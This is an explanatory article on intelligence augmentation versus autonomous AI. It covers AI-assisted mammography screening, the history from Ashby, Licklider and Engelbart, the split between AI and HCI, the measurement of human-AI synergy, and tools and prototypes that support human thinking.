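# Intelligence augmentation research: aims, directions and safety implications

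## What is intelligence augmentation, and in which two directions does it run?

Intelligence augmentation, or intelligence amplification, is the use of technology to increase people's ability to understand and solve problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined it as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his needs require, and to find solutions. This included understanding things faster and gaining a useful understanding of things that had been too complex to grasp. Engelbart gave the example of an architect who designs a building at a screen while a computer, which he called the architect's "clerk", draws the hillside site, fetches catalogue data and calculates when a window will throw glare onto the road.

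Artificial intelligence, as most people use the term, aims instead to build a machine that does the task itself. A program that took the survey data and produced a finished building design would be a success for AI, but it would not have made any architect more capable. Augmentation and AI can share hardware and even software, but in augmentation a person still does the task, with the machine's help.

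Most practical systems combine people and AI, so it matters which strengthens the other. In one direction, AI strengthens a person who stays in charge, and in the other, people strengthen an AI system that does the work. Breast cancer screening in Germany has an example of each, both built on software from the company Vara.

### One classifier, two arrangements

The software is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, here ranging from clearly normal to highly suspicious. Training gives it this ability by adjusting its internal numbers on many examples until its outputs come close to the right answers.

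Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could open scans in a viewer with the classifier built in. The viewer tags some scans as normal in the worklist. It also has a safety net, an alert that appears if the radiologist first reads a scan unaided and sees nothing where the classifier found something highly suspicious. The alert marks the spot and prompts a second look, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. Among about 261,000 women whose scans went through this viewer, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women were found to have cancer. Screening with the tool found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so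 the study was not a randomised trial, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those choices.

The reverse arrangement starts with the doctors' labels. For an earlier version of the system, radiologists outlined suspicious regions that biopsies had confirmed, and the classifier learned from the outlines and the biopsy results. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a workflow in which the classifier decides every case it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. On past scans from two sites not used in training, a single radiologist had caught 87.2% of the cancers that screening found, and the classifier alone caught 84.6%. The referral workflow caught 2.6 percentage points more than the radiologist, with slightly fewer false alarms, and the AI cleared 63% of the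 scans by itself. These figures come from past scans, and the dataset left out cancers that both original readers had missed.

Hospitals can already buy something similar for chest X-rays. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for 75 abnormalities, writes the report if it finds none, and otherwise forwards the image to a radiologist. Oxipit says in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* that the system reports alone only when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal.

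A small change is enough to get from one direction to the other. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the classifier tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group, and the programme would have called back 15% fewer women for further tests. But 20 women in the AI group had cancer despite a "normal" tag, and doctors would have missed it if they had not read those scans. The classifier is the same in both scenarios, so the direction depends on how people use an AI system and cannot be determined from the software alone.

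### Human in the loop, AI in the loop

Computer scientists tend to call any system that involves a person "human in the loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that the phrase covers two opposite kinds of system. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI runs the task and people supply labels, corrections or approval. Their example is a video recommender. Users can flag a bad suggestion, and the system takes this into account, but it still optimises its own objective and decides what to show. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the person runs the task and the AI supports them. Their example is a physician, who would treat patients with or without the AI. When the physician is about to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury, the AI points out that the patient has diabetes. The physician may reply that the patient is in acute pain and relief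 comes first, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription.

Bias enters the two kinds of system at different points. A human-in-the-loop system inherits bias from its data and from the people who taught it, and an adversary can feed it bad advice. In an AI-in-the-loop system, the reader can also introduce bias by misinterpreting the output or trusting it only when it agrees with them.

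*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* is a position paper and does not test these claims. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of system depends on how closely one looks. Checking a prescription for drug interactions is well defined, so a machine can do it with people correcting it, while the diagnosis around it is open-ended and better left to a doctor. One consultation can therefore contain a human-in-the-loop system inside an AI-in-the-loop one. The researchers also observe that today's large general-purpose models fit more easily into the human-in-the-loop role, with the AI as the main actor and people monitoring it. The best known of these are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own, including answers, arguments and computer code.

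The term "clinician in the loop" can mislead because it sounds like a guarantee that the doctor is in charge. It refers to clinicians reviewing and approving AI outputs before anyone acts on them, which the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend, according to the BMJ (2026). Under Natarajan and colleagues' definitions, a doctor who only approves the AI's outputs is working inside the AI's loop.

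### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related distinction using terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a machine assisted by a person. Doctorow's Pluralistic post *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* (2024) also uses a radiologist as an example. The radiologist is a centaur if an AI tool double-checks their readings and suggests a second look. Doctorow doubts that hospitals will pay for such a tool, because it adds to their costs and the radiologist reads fewer scans a day. He argues that vendors are really offering "radiologist-assisted AIs".

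The first half of his argument is weaker than he suggests. *ESR Essentials* (2025), from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study in which AI support raised the share of cancers that radiologists caught from 83% to 86%, while reading time hardly changed (146 versus 149 seconds). But he is right that the big saving comes from scans that no doctor reads.

Doctorow argues in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) that the deciding factor is who chose the arrangement. He describes a freelance writer whose summer reading guide, printed in a newspaper supplement, recommended books that did not exist. The man had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement, which would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers, and nobody could have done it alone without AI. Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of a transcription program to find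 a half-remembered quotation in 30 hours of podcasts. He decided when to use the program and checked the result against the audio.

This distinction differs slightly from the one between human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems. The freelancer formally controlled every line, and no software could overrule him, but his workload made that control worthless. In Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow* (2026), Doctorow describes the reverse centaur as "a peripheral to a machine" who steps in for whatever the machine cannot do. That description would also fit a radiologist who sees only the cases an AI refers, but a radiologist who had asked for that workflow and had time to do it well would see little resemblance between their own situation and the freelancer's.

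### Four tests of direction

Four questions bring these distinctions together. The table answers them for the two screening arrangements.

| Test | AI prompts, doctor decides | AI decides, doctor takes the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The screening programme, with the doctor weighing each case | The screening programme, through thresholds that apply to every case |
| Who has the last word? | The doctor, on every scan | The AI on confident cases, the doctor on the rest |
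| Whose performance do evaluators measure? | The doctor's, with and without the AI | The AI's, or that of the whole workflow |
| Who keeps the gain when the two separate? | The doctor, but only if the prompts taught them something | The AI, which retains what the labels taught it |

Engelbart (1963) wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* that the augmented person's work remains "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". Whether humans set the goal only weakly distinguishes the two arrangements in cancer screening, since people chose the goal in both. The arrangements differ in how people decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer detected. A doctor can decide this scan by scan, whereas Leibig and colleagues had to fix it beforehand in the thresholds. The test is more useful for an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many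 steps with little human direction and so chooses many intermediate aims itself. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

Having the last word is closely tied to oversight, which means people checking what an AI system does and being able to correct or stop it. A formal right of veto can be very useful or almost useless. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two devices that draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review, whereas older tools highlighted a spot and left the writing to the doctor. The radiologist can still change any sentence, but whether they will depends on how closely they look at an image that already comes with a fluent description. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans that the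 classifier left untagged. The difference could reflect misplaced trust, or easy scans could simply be quicker to read. The researchers had no reading times from the control group to distinguish between these explanations.

The measures evaluators choose show which direction they have in mind. For a human-in-the-loop system, they usually report the AI's accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall, or sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags). A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show whether doctors make better decisions with it. Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to judge AI-in-the-loop systems by the result the person wanted, such as patients' health. They consider ablation studies, which remove one component to see what changes, essential for this.

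The question of who keeps the gain goes back to educational research from before the web. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which appear while person and machine work together, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone afterwards. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, draws a similar distinction between tools in an essay for Nautilus. Expert abacus users learn to picture the abacus and can calculate without a real one. People who lose their satellite navigation are, in his view, no better at finding their way than when they started. Both kinds of tool augment a person during use, so this test separates cases that the other three do not. It also applies in the opposite direction, since the classifier would still use what it learned from the radiologists' tumour outlines if they all retired.

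The four answers may not agree. The freelancer, for example, had the final say but little other role. When the answers differ, giving each one separately is more informative than applying a single label to the arrangement.

### Augmentation effect and synergy

Whether a combination of person and AI counts as a success depends on what one compares it with. Write *H* for the performance of the person alone, *A* for the AI alone and *C* for the two together, on a scale where higher is better. Then:

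- augmentation effect = *C* − *H*
- synergy = *C* − max(*H*, *A*), where max(*H*, *A*) is the better of the two solo scores

Suppose a person alone gets 70% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80%, and the person with the AI's advice gets 76%. The augmentation effect is 76 − 70 = +6 points, and synergy is 76 − 80 = −4 points. The AI helped the person, but it would have done better alone. Over 100 cases, this could happen if the person corrected 6 of the AI's 20 mistakes but overruled 10 of its 80 correct answers (80 + 6 − 10 = 76).

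Synergy can never exceed the augmentation effect, because its baseline is at least as high. The two are equal when the person outperforms the AI. In Leibig and colleagues' simulation, the radiologist caught more cancers than the classifier, so the gain of 2.6 points is both synergy and an augmentation effect. The German field study compared radiologists with and without the tool, so the extra cancer detected per 1,000 women is an augmentation effect. Synergy can't be calculated for that study without a result for the AI alone.

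*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines both measures and notes that the augmentation effect is a sensible one to use where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where automation is a real option, people who praise human-AI teamwork usually have synergy in mind, since otherwise they could use whichever party is better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering 420 papers, found a positive augmentation effect but negative synergy on average. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so this evidence applies mostly to AI-in-the-loop arrangements and much less to workflows in which the AI decides and refers the hard cases to a person.

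## Why did augmenting people and building autonomous machines become separate programmes?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), coined the phrase "intelligence amplifier" to mean a machine that solves problems by itself. Within six years, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, and then Engelbart, had proposed that computers instead help people do their own thinking. For a while, one US government office funded both kinds of research.

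### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the limits of human ability. Tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he thought that searching for a genius to run a complicated society was as misguided as it would have been for Roman engineers to breed stronger slaves. Steam and electricity had since given a workman about 10,000 times the power of his own muscles, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

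Ashby argued that producing answers is easy. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1. That equation has 13 places, each with 50 possible letters and signs, so it is one of 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings, and selecting it takes about 73 yes-or-no choices, or bits. Ashby calculated that if one reads the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as a code, they produce the equation over 100,000 times a second. The mathematician's contribution is to reject the wrong equations. Ashby concluded that intelligence is a power of appropriate selection, measurable in bits.

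People can also amplify selection by making a small choice that sets off a larger one. Suppose someone chooses Green over one other plumber, which is a selection of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

Ashby's machine applied this to problems whose answers the designer does not know. The designer states the conditions a solution must meet and builds a device that stops only when they hold. Until then, the device keeps randomly disturbing the system that needs fixing, to which it is connected. Ashby had built a small version, the homeostat, which drew on about 300,000 random combinations of settings to bring four needles back to their central positions. For an economy, he suggested conditions such as fewer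 than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.

This is automation with a human goal, because people choose the conditions and the machine does everything else. The amplification is real, but the machine selects only for what the designer thought to specify. For example, it would also come to rest if a society met all three economic conditions by keeping everyone under curfew.

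### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise. No two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the data, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

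This evidence is thin, because Licklider observed only himself and soon found that he mostly kept records. He said the sampling was inadequate and hoped he wasn't typical. But the log was enough to identify a job for machines that required no artificial thinker, only fast searching, calculating and plotting in an order nobody could predict.

Computers of the time were badly suited to exploring a problem, because a programmer had to foresee every alternative. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receive 47 seconds' worth of calculation on a 20-foot sheet of paper. Licklider wanted a computer that could help people work out what their problem was and respond while they were still thinking about it. People would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and handle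 rare events. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results.

Licklider had also seen the opposite arrangement in some large control systems, where engineers had automated all they could and the remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiosis. They closely resemble what Doctorow now calls reverse centaurs.

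Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His concession made it easy to see augmentation as a stopgap, with autonomous machines as the real goal, although the writer Vernor Vinge later treated augmentation as itself a possible route to superhuman intelligence.

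### Engelbart's system

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term because he did not think anyone could make people themselves more intelligent. He accepted it after deciding that the intelligence being amplified belongs to a whole system, whose ability grows while the person's native ability stays the same. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. To write a memo, for example, a person needs the concept of a memo (language), pencil and paper (artefacts), a sensible order for planning, drafting and distributing (methodology), and enough practice to do all this (training).

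The parts depend on one another, so a small improvement in one can change the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts. Someone who can rearrange text easily can write a first draft in any order, then follow more complicated lines of thought, and then keep files that were previously too much trouble. A study would miss most of these effects if it measured only the time saved on copying, or if it ended before users had changed how they worked.

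To see how far tools shape thinking, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, he had to make the letters larger if he hurried, and writing the passage twice tired his arm. He asked what commerce, government or long written arguments would have looked like if nobody had ever had a lighter pencil. The experiment shows that a tool can restrict writing, but it cannot show the more interesting part of his hypothesis, that a civilisation with brick pencils would have developed different concepts.

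In his research plan, Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first, partly because one can test a program by checking whether it works. Programmers were also building the augmentation tools, so better tools would help them develop the next ones faster. Engelbart called this the plan's "regenerative feature", and it later became known as bootstrapping. The laboratory was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to obtain more.

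Even in this programme, the computer sometimes led. In a fictional demonstration in the 1962 report, a researcher called Joe asks the computer to help him define a concept. It asks him a series of questions, each depending on his last answer, and Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". But Joe started the process, and he can take the finished definition apart afterwards. For Engelbart, a person could give up control of a step and still be augmented, if they could understand and revise the result.

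### The laboratory's rise and decline

According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, the Air Force and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) jointly funded the 1962 study, and further funding then let Engelbart set up a research centre at SRI in Menlo Park, California. He demonstrated its work at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco in December 1968. During the 90-minute demonstration, he used a mouse to edit text, follow links between documents and work on a shared screen with colleagues in Menlo Park. Charles Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, remembers arriving without knowing what to expect and being "completely blown away".

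The laboratory lost this lead. In the early 1970s several of its engineers left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which was building computers for individual users. The laboratory's main government sponsor withdrew later in the decade, and SRI sold the system to the computer company Tymshare.

Part of the trouble was that Engelbart's framework included training and he was willing to demand a lot of it. He wrote that some research might allow changes requiring "years of special training". Joe and his colleagues use so many short commands that a psychologist has to devise memory aids for them, and they eventually switch to an artificial language. Users might gain a great deal from this effort, but few people will make it before they have seen the gain. Companies that sold computers to the public needed products that a beginner could use on the first day, so they adopted the mouse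 and the screen but dropped most of the methodology and training. Building the tools had also proved easier than finding out how to think better with them.

### Two fields

The split between the two programmes had as much to do with money and universities as with ideas. In 1962, Licklider became director of the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). His office supported Engelbart but spent far more on AI. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, puts the funding of Project MAC, a computing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at $14 million in 1963 and over $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars. Steady grants made AI researchers financially independent within their departments and established AI as a field. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people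 use computers and how to design them for that use, had no comparable funder.

Jonathan Grudin, who had worked on HCI inside AI groups at several companies and universities, was puzzled that two fields interested in computing and intelligent behaviour had so little to do with each other. He attributes the separation to practical differences between them.

| | Artificial intelligence | Human-computer interaction |
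|---|---|---|
| Aim | A machine that rivals human intelligence | Better use of software that is about to spread widely |
| Origins | Mathematics and engineering | Psychology |
| Main backers | Governments, which could wait | Companies, which wanted products soon |
| Equipment | Expensive mainframes and workstations | Computers that many people could afford |
| Typical test | Can the program prove the theorem or win the game? | Can people use the program? |

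AI researchers' predictions widened the gap. In 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT told *Life* magazine that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. If he was right, research on text editors and screen layouts was a waste of time, since intelligent machines would soon solve any remaining interface problems. AI's founders had also wanted, in the words of AI pioneer John McCarthy, "to get away from studying human behavior", but HCI researchers had to study it because they judged a design by watching people try it.

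The two fields also competed for money and students. Grudin finds that HCI grew mostly when AI was out of favour. After a British report criticised AI in 1973 and ARPA's speech-understanding programme ended in 1975, HCI laboratories formed at Xerox, IBM and elsewhere, and the field gained its main professional society in 1982. AI funding then returned in response to a large Japanese programme. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative reached $400 million in 1988, and an industry consortium with a strong AI programme turned down some HCI proposals because they did not promise a tenfold rise in productivity. HCI expanded again when DARPA lost patience with AI around 1990.

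Some of this could be coincidence. Cheap personal computers would have created demand for usable software whatever happened to AI, and the Macintosh succeeded in 1985, in the middle of an AI boom. But the two fields also competed directly for funding. In the early 1990s the US National Science Foundation moved much of its budget for research on human interaction to AI topics, to make up for DARPA's cuts.

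In a 1994 lecture published as *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996), the computer scientist Fred Brooks complained that AI had absorbed too large a share of public research money and, worse, the best minds of a generation. He summarised his alternative as "IA > AI", meaning that at any given level of technology, a mind and a machine together can beat a machine that imitates a mind. If a computer ever beat the world chess champion, he wanted a rematch in which the champion had a good chess tool, and he would bet on the champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Kasparov played without a computer, so the match did not settle Brooks's bet.

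Brooks's inequality is a claim of synergy, and it has not held up as a general law, since Vaccaro and colleagues found negative synergy on average. But his case for tools doesn't depend on it. He argued that a toolmaker succeeds only when the users do, and his own group's tools had to be easy enough for a full professor to use and productive enough to be worth the professor's effort. Engelbart, by contrast, expected users to train for years. Brooks's standard also put a burden on his teams, which he estimated spent about a quarter of their professional effort on routine work for the chemists and other scientists they were helping.

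Terry Winograd worked in AI before moving to HCI, and *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* describes his early program for understanding natural language as a milestone in AI. In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) agreed that people often see the two communities as opposed, but argued that the deeper disagreement is between a rationalistic orientation and a design orientation. Researchers with a rationalistic orientation try to capture knowledge in a formal model and build the system from it, while those with a design orientation start from how people act in a particular setting and revise the system as they learn. Both orientations exist in both fields, so an HCI department could still build a tool around a formal model that doesn't match its actual users.

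By 2009, AI and HCI seemed likely to reunite. Spaulding, Gajos and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Usable intelligent interactive systems* that face detection in cameras and product recommendations had become so ordinary that people no longer thought of them as AI. Grudin expected falling computing costs to bring the fields together, because AI could now run on the machines that HCI researchers studied. AI did reach ordinary users, but AI researchers continued to measure progress mainly by what a system can do alone.

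### Why benchmarks favour autonomy

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer can run a new model on it overnight, compare the score with everyone else's, and repeat the test after each change. Researchers usually call a benchmark solved when the best system outperforms people. This procedure doesn't reward a model for asking a useful question, explaining its answers or leaving its user better informed. A model that is more accurate on its own can also make a team of people and models perform worse, if the people can no longer predict where it will go wrong.

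In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so testing people and AI together would steer developers towards augmenting people instead of replacing them. Such tests could also measure helpfulness and interpretability directly, because they show whether a person can use the AI's explanation. Brynjolfsson had also warned of an economic risk, the "Turing Trap", in which workers lose bargaining power to machines that imitate them.

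A position paper from 2026 develops a similar proposal in more detail. It keeps standalone benchmarks as a first tier, because they are fast and cheap and because some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to work by themselves. In the second tier, language models simulate human users so that developers can compare many designs for collaboration. The third tier uses real participants, but only when a system is close to release or when nobody yet knows how well teams perform in a field. Besides the quality and speed of the work, evaluators would record whether people rely on the AI at the right times, keep a sense of control and learn anything.

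The obvious objection is that trials with people take too much time and work. They need ethical approval, recruitment and supervision, while AI developers are used to testing a new version within hours. The tiers are meant to reduce this burden by involving people only in tests for the most important decisions. But the proposal acknowledges that simulated users probably show too little of real people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. A developer who optimised a product for simulated users could therefore make it worse for real ones and find out only at the third tier.

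Human variability makes the trials larger as well as slower. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of σ, and evaluators want to detect a difference of δ between two AI systems, using a separate group of people for each. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

people. If σ is 15 points and δ is 5, that is about 140 people per group, and detecting a difference of 2.5 points takes four times as many. Letting each person work with both systems reduces the number, but then what people learn from one system can affect how they use the other.

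The 2026 paper replies that other sciences have long dealt with variable participants. It suggests that researchers start by learning to measure one source of variation, people's skill at working with AI. This would also help with reproducibility. A team repeating a trial two years later may recruit people with far more practice, and without a measure of skill it could mistake the effect of that practice for an improvement in the AI.

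Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers have tested people with computers for decades, but AI researchers can't easily borrow their methods. The established measures of trust, mental effort and shared understanding rely on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who think aloud. These are hard to apply to a public leaderboard, which may receive hundreds of entries from anonymous teams. The leaderboard would need a substitute measure taken from session logs, and researchers would first have to show that it tracks trust, effort or understanding. Otherwise developers would train their systems to score well on the substitute without improving what it is meant to measure. Another objection is that no single score can cover every kind of collaboration. The proposed solution is for evaluators to weight the measures differently. When a person supervises an AI, they would emphasise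 how many errors the person catches and how well the person's attention holds up. When two parties write together, they would give more weight to how smooth the exchange is.

AI safety researchers already run some centaur evaluations. When they test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they often run an uplift study, which measures how much more a person can achieve with access to AI. They do this because testing the model alone could badly underestimate the danger.

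For useful work, the 2026 paper suggests a pilot in software engineering. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems in open-source programs: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Including both solo conditions would let evaluators calculate synergy as well as the augmentation effect. Participants would also solve separate problems unaided before and after, to show whether they keep any of the gain. The reasons for starting with software are much the same as Engelbart's in 1962: programmers are easy to find, and it is fairly clear whether a program works. But these circumstances also make it easiest to train and test an AI without human help, so a good result for teams in software would be little evidence about work in which people have to decide what counts as success.

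## How do AI tools strengthen human thinking?

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) distinguish two ways of using computers to help people think. In cognitive outsourcing, people ask a computer for an answer, such as the best move in a Go position. In cognitive transformation, they absorb a tool's operations and go on thinking with them, as mathematicians did after Descartes showed in 1637 how to write geometry as algebra. Similarly, experienced Photoshop users think about applying a clone stamp to a layer, a thought nobody could have had before such programs existed.

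Few AI tools transform how their users think. Many only find evidence or raise questions about a draft. This can still help a great deal, and it differs from outsourcing as long as the user has to form the judgement.

### New operations to think with

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter on a grid of 64 × 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Their tool uses a neural network that learned from more than 50,000 fonts to draw the whole letter from only 40 numbers. To make a control for boldness, the user drags several bold fonts into one box and several ordinary ones into another. The program averages the 40 numbers over each group and subtracts:

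*b* = average(bold fonts) − average(ordinary fonts)

Adding a little of *b* to the numbers for any other font makes that font bolder. Users can build controls in the same way for serifs or any other quality they can illustrate with examples.

The tool produces a better result than a naive program, which would thicken every stroke of a capital "A" and soon fill in the small enclosed space at the top. The tool keeps the letter legible by lowering the crossbar and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, as professional designers do. The network learned this rule from the fonts without anyone programming it, and someone who has never studied type design can apply it with the control.

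Carter and Nielsen did not test whether users absorbed any of this. They consider "is it helping humans think and create in new ways?" a subjective question that is hard to measure. Their long-term test is whether artists and scientists adopt such tools and use them to do things that were otherwise impossible. This standard is demanding, but it takes a long time to apply and gives a developer little help in choosing between two versions of a tool next month.

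Carter and Nielsen expect the best interfaces to seem strange at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions at a workshop in 1948, he mystified the audience, while Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra won immediate acclaim. The two methods were mathematically equivalent, but physicists gradually found the diagrams more powerful. Carter and Nielsen conclude that an interface beginners can use at once probably contains little that would change how they think. Engelbart also expected people to train to use his tools, and he lost most of his potential users as a result. The chatbot, which requires only ordinary language, has since become the usual way to use AI. Exceptions include Loom, an interface in which a writer steers a language model through a branching tree of possible continuations.

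### Finding and weighing evidence

Elicit is a research assistant that began at the nonprofit Ought and now belongs to a separate company. It helps with the kind of clerical work Licklider complained of, making separate studies comparable. The user types a question, and Elicit searches a large database for papers related in meaning, even if they use different words. A language model then summarises each paper's findings. The user adds columns to the resulting table, such as sample size or dose, and the model fills in the cells from the papers and shows the passages it relied on. The user decides which studies to exclude and what conclusions to draw from the rest.

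Checking the table is the difficult part. If it has 40 papers and eight columns, and the model fills in 95% of the cells correctly, 16 of the 320 cells are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Looking up every passage would use up much of the time saved. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought*, a research project on AI that helps people think better, uses the word "co-audit" for interfaces that help with such checks. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how visible the errors are and how much harm a mistake would do.

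The Microsoft team watched 15 spreadsheet users analyse data with AI. The AI quickly found them datasets and code and suggested hypotheses they had not considered. But the users often got stuck when they could not tell whether a long and sometimes vague answer was correct. They coped by checking its citations, testing the code or asking again.

A company can measure a search tool's performance by counting how many relevant papers it finds and how many table cells it fills in correctly. To measure the tool's effect on users' thinking, an evaluator would have to give people the same question with and without the tool and compare their conclusions with those of a careful review. The evaluator could also plant a few errors in the table and see how many of them users notice.

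Newer "deep research" tools write the whole literature review, so the user approves the tool's assessment of the studies instead of weighing them personally. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains two ideas that would help users check a review before approving it. One is a button that compares a claim with the paper it cites and shows the two passages side by side. The other, more ambitious idea is provenance tracing, in which software splits a document into separate claims, follows each through its citations to the original data, and scores every link. It would also look for circular citations, where several papers support a claim only by citing one another.

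### Questions instead of drafts

When an AI tool writes the first draft, its user can be left with little to do except approve the draft. Microsoft researchers surveyed 319 professionals and found that work with AI was shifting from doing tasks to overseeing them. People who were confident in their own abilities examined the AI's output more critically, while those with little confidence were more likely to trust it too much. The survey can't show that confidence makes people more critical, but it suggests that the people who most need to check an AI's output are the least likely to do so.

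The team's alternative is AI that challenges the user. *Tools for Thought* describes one version, "provocations", which are short critiques attached to the AI's own suggestions. *It makes you think* (2025) tested them on the task of choosing a shortlist from a table:

1. The user loads the table and states the objective.
2. The AI suggests factors for ranking the rows.
3. Each factor comes with a note on its limitations, risks and biases. A factor such as years of experience might carry a warning that it penalises people who changed career.
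4. The user applies, edits or rejects factors, and the table re-sorts itself.

The study had 24 participants and compared the tool with a version that lacked step 3. People who saw the provocations questioned and modified the AI's suggestions more, and their shortlists varied more from person to person. The researchers wanted variety because they worried that everyone using the same AI would end up with the same ranking. However, there was no correct shortlist, so some of the extra variety could have come from worse choices.

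Several other prototypes from the project interrupt or question people at different points in their work.

| Prototype | What it does | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtendAI | Asks investors to explain a decision, then comments on their reasoning | 21 | More diversified portfolios than with direct recommendations, but more effort and fewer new ideas |
| Meeting Purpose Assistant | Asks people before a meeting what it is for and what would count as success | 18 | Participants noticed overlooked concerns, and some restructured or cancelled meetings |
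| Goal reminders during meetings | Displays how the talk relates to the goal, or interrupts when it drifts | 15 | People welcomed the display and found the interruptions effective but socially disruptive |
| Dynamic prompt controls | Turns a request into options the user can adjust | 16 | Users felt more in control, but the controls took more mental effort and were less predictable |

The portfolios and the cancelled meetings are changes in behaviour, but the other results are mostly self-reported, and groups this small can't give precise estimates. Researchers are aware of the problem. A 2025 workshop brought together 56 researchers, designers and others, and its summary, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), still treats the choice of theories and metrics as an open question.

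In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements, then ran the advertisements on major social media platforms and counted clicks, a measure that did not depend on the participants' opinions. Some participants worked without AI. Others used a language model either as a ghostwriter, which produced the text, or as a sounding board, which commented on text the participant had written.

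Non-experts wrote better advertisements with the sounding board, and their texts became closer in meaning to those of experts. The ghostwriter brought no significant benefit, and experts who used it did worse than experts without AI. Chen and Chan attribute the experts' worse results to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), which reanalyses the experiment from the perspective of collaboration design, emphasises that people with the ghostwriter revised their drafts less.

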